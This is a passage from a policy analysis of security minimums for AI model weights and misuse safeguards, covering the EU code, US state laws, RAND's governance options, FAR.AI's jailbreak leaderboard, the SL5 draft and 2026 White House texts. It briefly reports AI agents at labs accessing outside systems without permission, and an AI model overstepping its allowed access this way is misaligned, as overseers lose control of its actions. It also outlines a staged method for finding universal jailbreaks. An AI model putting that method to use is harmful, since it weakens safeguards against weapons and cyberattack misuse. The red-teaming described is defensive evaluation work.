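
### Who signed

The Commission published its list of signatories on 1 August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral all signed the full code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

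Four of the five American frontier labs therefore accepted the security chapter. One of them, xAI, promises in its own framework to protect against motivated attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to the least a signatory can put in its Security Goal. So the final text requires roughly what the signatory that promised least was willing to promise in public, as Underdal's law predicts. The timing weakens this inference, because the current version of xAI's framework dates from 20 August 2025, three weeks after the company said it would sign, and xAI may have written it with the code in mind.

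Meta's refusal to sign the code is evidence against a simple version of the claim that shared minimums settle at the level the weakest lab accepts. If the drafters lowered the level to keep every lab in, they failed, and the code went ahead without Meta. Meta could not block it because the code did not need its consent and because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs.

Its objections were also mostly about law and scope, not model weights, so there is no reason to think a stricter security clause would have driven away the other signatories. A company that had accepted 25 security objectives, five-day incident reports and an official's access to its Security Goal would not obviously have refused to sign over an SL3 requirement.

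The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists the code's commitments alongside the safety frameworks of the signatories and of Meta, which did not sign. Its table also lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Outsiders can use a published code to assess companies that never agreed to it.

### What the AI Act requires of a company that does not sign

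Meta, like other companies covered by Article 55, must provide "adequate" cybersecurity. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on a website that explains the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, companies may show that they comply by appropriate methods other than following the code. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may get more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about them. Signing helps a company show that it complies, but according to the code's third draft, it is not conclusive proof.

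The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order a company to restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

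The Commission could use these powers to set the security level that the code left out. If it decided that a lab's protection was inadequate because a criminal gang could have defeated it, every other company would learn that "adequate" means at least SL3, and a court would decide whether the Commission was right. The American energy regulator raised utilities' security rules in a similar way, by rejecting wording that the industry had written for itself. The Commission would have a harder job, because it would have to defend its reading of a single word without an approved standard to support it.

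Raising the security level in the code itself would take longer. The AI Office can encourage updates, but under the third draft each signatory kept the right to decide whether to sign them. A company that accepted the code in 2025 can therefore decline a version that includes SL4 and show compliance in its own way instead.

The talks were also unusual because the Commission could have imposed common rules without the companies' consent if the code had not been ready by August 2025 or the AI Office had found it inadequate. A credible threat of this kind should make reluctant companies accept stricter terms. It may have done so here, since the code is much more detailed than any earlier promise. But the threat was weaker than it looked, because nobody knew whether the Commission's own rules would have named a security level either.

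### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a stronger security rule than the state has now. It would have required developers of the largest models to have reasonable protections against theft and misuse, appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", a term that covers state hackers. It would also have required a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, so the veto is not evidence that the security clause was too strict.

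California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish a framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a security level, specify a class of attacker or require an outside audit. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

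The law turns a lab's voluntary promise into a legal duty, which is an improvement on the White House pledge but gives lawyers a reason to make the promise smaller. A lab that publishes "we will reach SL4 before training our next model" can break the law by being late, while one that publishes "we use industry-standard controls" would have to do something outrageous to break it. An ambitious lab can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then read those reasons, and the risk of embarrassment is the main thing that keeps labs from lowering the level.

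SB 53 requires companies to report the theft of model weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53. The European code would require a report within five days of the theft's discovery.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for cybersecurity protections that took "sophisticated actors" into account. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework that covers the security of their weights, and they must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Like California, New York lets each company choose its own security level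 and does not require an outside security audit.

According to Nee, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards for their weights. This closes a gap in the California and New York laws, under which a company could in principle comply by publishing an honest description of weak security. However, the requirement does not set a security level, because a locked server room and a completely isolated network are both safeguards against theft. An auditor, official or judge checking a company's compliance has to decide what level of security is enough.

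In the EU, California and New York, an earlier text described a capable attacker and a later one did not. Only the EU texts plainly treated weight security as a subject of its own, but three cases are still hard to treat as a coincidence. A clause about capable attackers is the most expensive part of a security rule to comply with, and few voters would notice its removal.

### RAND's four ways of governing security

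Mitch and colleagues predict that voluntary schemes will set weaker requirements. Drawing on case studies of older industries, they sketch four arrangements for AI security in the United States. Under the strictest, Congress would pass a law and create an institute in the Department of Commerce to enforce standards on developers of high-risk models. The standards would include explicit goals for defending against state attackers, and government teams would test the labs by trying to break in. Companies would file quarterly risk reports, and the institute could suspend the operations of a lab that failed.

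The second arrangement would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government, with high, medium and low tiers based on how sensitive the data was. Outside assessors would check the companies, which could lose their authorisation. The third would be an industry body that certified its members and listed them in a public register. In the fourth, companies would regulate themselves, and the government would share intelligence, help write standards, and offer to run break-in tests and vet staff.

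| Arrangement | Security expected | Compliance expected | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | High | High | High |
| Condition of federal purchases | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues expect the middle two schemes to set lower requirements because companies can stay out of them. The pressure to be lenient would be strongest under industry certification, because the governing committees would work by consensus and a company that stayed out would lose only some reputation. Companies cannot opt out of the legal regime, so the regulator can set higher requirements.

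The European code supports the first half of the prediction because, over seven months, it lost its security level, its coverage of well-resourced attackers and its compulsory outside reviews. Although the code is voluntary, signing it gives a company an easier way to meet a legal duty it cannot escape. This is probably why the code still requires much more than the White House pledge or the Seoul commitments did.

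Article 55 and the three state laws are all compulsory, but none is known to set a level of weight security in its text. California's law calls for less protection than Europe's voluntary code, the reverse of what the ratings by Mitch and colleagues suggest. However, Mitch and colleagues were judging a complete regime, with a regulator, a standard, inspections and penalties, and the American laws contain only parts of one. Their rating describes what a strong law could achieve but does not predict which law a legislature will pass, and companies that cannot veto a law can still lobby against its strictest clauses.

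A law can stop companies from opting out, but someone still has to set the security level. Where the law leaves that to each company, as in California, the least willing lab can choose a low level for itself without having to persuade the others.

### The case against a strict legal minimum

Mitch and colleagues list limits on innovation, barriers for small firms and damage to American competitiveness among the risks of strict rules. The worry about small firms is the easiest to answer. California's revenue threshold keeps them out of the main duties, and Europe's exemption for models weaker than open ones releases most companies that are not near the frontier. Both solutions have drawbacks. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train one of the best models in the world and still fall below California's revenue threshold, even though thieves would have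 as much reason to steal its model as one from a company with high revenue.

The objection that security slows work is a better one, but mainly at SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts could not agree on what would work. A legislature that required SL4 on a short deadline would impose a standard whose details nobody had settled. Companies would either miss the deadline or adopt cheaper measures and call them SL4.

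Rules also go out of date. For this reason, the second European text does not require a fixed set of safeguards against misuse, which might become useless or even harmful. Its next commitment, on security, nevertheless names SL3. The difference is reasonable, because a list of controls goes out of date much faster than a description of the attacker, as the guidance for American chemical plants did. A law could name the class of attacker and let a regulator revise the list of controls each year. Attackers in that class would still get better, but the companies would be responsible for keeping up with them.

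The hardest objection to answer is that strict security rules would not bind rivals abroad. The AI Act covers any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, but no European or American law reaches a Chinese lab that serves only Chinese customers. If strict security slowed American labs by a few months a year and did not slow Chinese labs, the United States would lose part of its lead. Supporters of strict rules have a strong reply, that theft can also end a lead quickly. If a rival six months behind steals a lab's weights, the lab is no longer ahead of that rival.

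Which argument is stronger depends on how long a given security level delays a lab and how likely it is to prevent a theft, and nobody has measured either. Suppose a lab has a twelve-month lead, which it would lose entirely if a rival state stole its model. Without a rule, the chance of theft is 30 percent, so the expected loss is 3.6 months. A rule that delays the lab by two months and cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent lowers the expected loss to three months, two from the delay and one from the remaining risk to its ten-month lead. The rule is slightly better than no rule, but it would be worse if the delay were four months. On these assumptions, SL3 is easy to defend as a legal minimum, but SL5 is hard to defend until somebody finds a way to reach it without stopping the lab's work.

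## Minimums proposed in 2026 and how far they exceed current practice

The European code and the American state laws leave each company to decide how well it protects its model weights. During 2026 a research non-profit, an industry task force and the White House published texts that could have set a common minimum. The texts differ in who has to accept them, whether they cover weights, how they compare with what labs already do, and what happens to a lab that falls short. The White House accord came in the autumn, prompted by the news in July that labs' own AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission.

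### A standard assembled from defences already in use

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on 29 July 2026, along with a leaderboard comparing four leading models. The standard covers misuse by people who access a model through its developer. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor a model's reasoning before it answers, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards.

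The standard described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of a common kind can reliably get practical help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack. Other frontier developers have publicly described all the defences a lab would need to meet this standard, and already use them in their own products.

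Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the week of 13 July. They broke known jailbreaks into parts and recombined the parts into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. They tried the attacks with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

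Running every attack on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so testing was done in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least half of another 24. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests in the field. One that succeeded on at least three-quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak, because somebody could reuse it for almost any request of that kind.

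| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok, and about one in 56 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the other two models, so the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on what one would cost. All the costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

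Scoring errors are too small to explain the gap between the two pairs of models. Timm and colleagues compared the automated graders with human judgments on 600 examples. The graders wrongly counted a failed attack as a success in 2.3 percent of cases and missed about 24 percent of the real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. But nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so some of the instructions may not work. FAR.AI also left out stronger attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI do not prove that their models are safe.

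### Why this standard can exceed the weakest lab's practice but not the best

A standard based on existing defences can require a lot of a careless lab and nothing new of a careful one. If the five imaginary labs copied their standard from lab E, it would be set at 70 on the 100-point scale, so E would change nothing and A would have to rise from 20. In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack, and Google and xAI would have to improve to match them.

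A standard that used only existing defences could still exceed every lab's practice by combining one company's best filter with another's best monitoring, if no company had both. FAR.AI's standard doesn't appear to do this, since two companies resisted everything in the test.

FAR.AI could set the level this high because it needed nobody's agreement. It sent the companies a full version of the report before publication so that they could correct mistakes and fix weaknesses, but they had no vote on the standard. It didn't need their help with the tests either, because anyone can buy access to these models and try to misuse them. If the four companies had negotiated the standard by consensus, Google and xAI would have had to accept one that their current products failed.

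The standard also weakens a common objection that nobody knows how to meet a strict minimum, because two competitors already resist these attacks. Catching up still takes time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work, and point to defences that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Safeguards also don't improve automatically with each new model. The expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but random search found more overall on Grok 4.5.

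FAR.AI intends to raise the standard as attacks and defences develop. The minimum would then rise with the best labs' safeguards, and each improvement at one lab could become a requirement for its rivals. A careful lab might welcome this for the reason Salop and Scheffman gave, that the cost falls on its competitors. But if the leading labs stopped improving their safeguards, the standard could rise only by requiring something that no developer had yet put into production.

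A lab that falls short gets a bad result on a public leaderboard, with no other consequence unless somebody acts on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchases, use it to decide which models to test most carefully, or treat it as a reference point in international talks. A purchasing rule would put some pressure on Google and xAI, as long as they wanted government contracts.

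Publishing the results might also have an effect FAR.AI doesn't want, because a leaderboard with two failing models is the kind of evidence OpenAI would need to use its matching clause. The clause would still require OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but that would not be difficult if the rival's model costs $58 to break.

### Misuse safeguards do not protect weights

A lab could score perfectly on FAR.AI's leaderboard and still have its weights stolen. Filters and monitors run on the developer's own computers, between the model and the customer, so a thief who runs a stolen copy leaves them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but removing it is cheap, as Ladish's group showed with Llama 2.

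FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so safety depends on the weakest models within reach. A thief seeking a certain capability can likewise choose among the labs that have it. However, outsiders can measure a model's resistance to misuse more easily than a lab's weight security. FAR.AI could test Grok without asking xAI, but a researcher who tried to steal xAI's weights to test their security would be committing a crime. An independent test of weight security needs the lab's permission, and the lab with the weakest security has the most reason to refuse.

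FAR.AI's method could still produce a standard for protecting weights, by listing the protections that at least two leading labs already have. The list might require several people to approve any access, a practice both Anthropic and OpenAI describe. It would probably improve security at the labs that lag behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no higher than SL3, so a list drawn from their practice would stop some criminals and few states. The method works well for misuse because the best labs' safeguards are already fairly good against common attacks, but even those labs' weight security is too weak against the attackers who worry governments most.

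GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations because developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work or how they compare. Like FAR.AI's standard, it does not cover theft.

### A draft standard above every lab's practice

The SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026 and describes what a lab would need to resist a top-priority operation by a leading state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that some requirements depart significantly from current practice. The Institute for Security + Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the best current practice in the industry does not reach SL5.

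Six of the task force's staff wrote the draft, with substantial contributions from lab employees. The task force says its technical group has 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre companies. A separate group of senior people advises on direction. The people thanked in the acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. Nobody on the list, which was not final, is identified as a Meta or xAI employee.

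According to the draft, the people on the list do not necessarily endorse it. Their involvement is evidence that some of the labs' own specialists consider these measures worth planning for, but not that their employers would agree to them, since security staff usually want more protection than the executives who pay for it.

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It would put the development and training of the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would be kept in more isolated areas, each inside a single building, where only approved and signed software could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence failed.

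This design would be hard to reconcile with the way labs work now. Labs may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices that someone carries between buildings. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites update each other once a day by physical delivery.

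Elsewhere the draft makes allowances for competition. Researchers could work from an office in a city such as San Francisco instead of moving to a remote site. The office would have to meet the same building rules and connect through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting could enter the most sensitive rooms alone, and even they would need a second person present for the work.

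The draft calls for AI processors that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine, but these are not yet available. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell processors still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial processors are not designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so the labs would have to persuade chip makers to add them long before the chips were needed.

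The draft covers more than RAND's version of SL5, which concerns only the theft of weights. The task force also wants to protect research methods, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

#### An option that each lab controls

The task force says it aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the ability to switch it on within six months of choosing to. This is not a minimum, because a lab may decide not to prepare, or prepare and never switch it on, and no organisation can punish it for either choice.

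The draft also leaves two decisions to the lab. The strict rules apply to models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization", so a lab that sets a high threshold may have no model that qualifies. The draft also lets the lab's own chief security officer or site manager approve the building, a job that government rules for secret facilities give to an official. If a government turned the draft into law without changing these two points, a reluctant lab could mostly avoid its very demanding technical requirements.

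This freedom helps explain how the task force could propose minimums so far above current practice. Underdal's law limits only texts that the parties must accept, and nobody has to accept this one. The task force could therefore ask what would stop a state and leave the question of consent until later. However, publishing the draft does not by itself change any lab's security.

The timing may also be a problem. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a lab that is close to automating its own research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The task force's host institute thinks labs on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. A lab that has not started on the buildings and hardware could not switch to SL5 in six months.

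Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the plan is feasible even in principle. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. They expect to revise the draft substantially.

### The June order and the review that became shorter

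Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers of models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA uses secret tests to decide which models qualify. Participating developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

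The order sets no requirement for how labs protect their weights. Its policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section makes this a duty for labs. Its only security conditions for frontier models concern the government's access, which must come with suitable confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protection, apparently to protect the lab's model while officials examine it. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer that does not take part breaks no rule.

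The final version of Trump's AI executive order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the 90-day period was in an earlier draft, which Politico published. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text, and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

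As with the European code, the public can see a requirement become weaker between drafts. But the case does not fit Underdal's law neatly, because the President stopped the stricter text and he didn't have to comply with it. One commentator quoted by PPC Land named the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser, among those who had pushed back. Fortune adds that several companies had planned to send executives to the May signing. Their plans to attend don't mean they liked the document, but they suggest that some labs could have accepted the longer review. If so, the final requirement was weaker than at least some of the companies would have accepted. The case concerns a review period, so it is only indirect evidence about how officials would treat a costly rule on weights.

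### A memorandum that offers help to willing companies

Three days later, the White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which comes closer to addressing weights. It gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include threat intelligence, practice attacks, staff vetting, better protection for data centres, and security research that companies could not do alone.

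Several of these items match what the SL5 Task Force says the labs lack, especially vetting and joint research. Such help can raise a lab's acceptance limit, as it did for the imaginary labs A and B, but the memorandum requires nothing in return. A lab can accept the intelligence briefings and keep its security where it is, or turn down the offer. The arrangement is close to self-regulation with government help, the option that Mitch and colleagues rated lowest for security.

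The memorandum orders officials to write baseline AI security practices for the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government that handle national security. These could affect a lab indirectly, because agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies calls for rigorous security measures for the AI systems that agencies adopt, so a supplier could lose business over an insecure product. But the policy covers the systems that agencies use, and a lab may keep other copies of the same weights elsewhere. Agency heads can also grant exceptions of up to a year.

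Proposals from outside the government also rely on voluntary participation. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and to data centres that hold their weights, to help detect threats. This would be useful even without a minimum, since a lab may not know that a state has broken into its network. But a lab that worried about sharing its systems with an intelligence agency could refuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that the labs jointly commit to stronger security by updating their safety frameworks. Each lab would have to agree to the change, so the least willing lab would have as much influence as in any other consensus agreement.

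### The White House accord leaves out weights

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. All five American frontier labs signed, including xAI, which had stayed out of the 2023 pledge, and Meta, which had refused to sign the European code.

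The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers. Each company will monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the results.

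None of the four layers covers theft of model weights, though a company that stops its AI agents from reaching forbidden systems may also stop them from copying the weights. A company could satisfy all four layers and still let hundreds of employees download its best model. The accord therefore sets an even lower standard for protecting weights than the Seoul commitments, which at least retained a promise to invest in security.

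The accord is stricter than the 2023 pledge because its signatories have agreed to let an outsider inspect them. This supports the view that the companies that made the pledge would have tolerated private audits if somebody had insisted, although the July incidents may have made the accord's signatories more willing.

The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company with modest controls that work as designed would pass, while an audit would find problems at a company whose ambitious controls sometimes fail. This gives companies some reason to promise less, as California's law does.

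The signatories also agreed to meet and develop shared standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to write a security minimum for model weights. If they decide by consensus, the level will depend on the company that wants the lowest minimum, and one of the six, Nvidia, mainly supplies processors to the others. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law eventually, but gives no date or condition.

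| Text | Who has to accept it | Does it cover weights? | Compared with current practice | What happens to a lab that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's standard | Nobody | No | Above two of the four labs tested, level with the other two | A poor public result |
| SL5 draft | Each lab that chooses to use it | Yes | Above every lab | Nothing |
| June order | Developers that join the review | No | Sets no security level | Nothing |
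| June memorandum | Companies that want help | Yes, through assistance | Sets no level for labs | Nothing, unless a supplier loses a contract |
| September accord | The six signatories | No | Sets no level, but adds outside audits | Bad publicity |

The two texts that set a security level above at least one lab's current practice came from groups that didn't need the labs' agreement, while the text signed by every American frontier lab doesn't set a level.

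### Agreement first, or levels set by agencies

A law could create the obligation that all these texts lack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the June order, proposed a national framework. It cited models' growing ability to assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that OpenAI's chief executive was meeting leaders of Congress that week, and that two members of Congress from different parties had their own draft bill.

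Congress could start such a framework with safeguards that companies already agree on and tighten them later, as OpenAI's October blueprint reportedly favours. Or it could tell agencies to set the levels, which is reportedly the approach in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November.

Suppose agencies would need two years to write a rule at 60, and all five imaginary labs would agree to 30 in the meantime. If the rule is certain to arrive, starting with the agreement is better, because Lab A moves from 20 to 30 at once and still reaches 60 on time.

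Beginning with an agreement may make a stricter rule less likely, because legislators can say that they have already dealt with the problem. Suppose that without an early agreement, there is a 60 percent chance of a rule that sets protection at 60, and protection is otherwise 20. The expected protection of the easiest target after two years is then 44 (36 plus 8). If an early agreement at 30 cuts the chance of the later rule to 40 percent, the expected protection is 42. The agreement lowers expected protection if it cuts the chance of the rule below about 47 percent.

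That calculation treats every point on the scale as equally valuable, which favours the early agreement. If the likely thief is a state that can defeat anything below 60, lab A is no safer at 30 than at 20, so only the chance of reaching 60 matters. Against amateurs and small criminal gangs, the step from 20 to 30 may help a great deal. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on which thieves the law is meant to stop.

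Voluntary standards have not always led to laws. A law followed the electric utilities' voluntary standard within two years, but only after a huge blackout. Three years after the 2023 pledge, the White House was still asking for voluntary commitments. A law could reduce the risk of delay by naming the stricter level and the date it takes effect, so that postponing it would require a new decision by Congress. If the law only promised to consider stricter rules when the science is ready, companies could keep arguing that it isn't.

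Agencies might not choose a high level either. An agency that had to defend its rule in court might prefer SL3 to SL4, because experts still dispute the measures for SL4. Officials also answer to the president, who in 2026 rejected a review that some of the companies seemed ready to accept.
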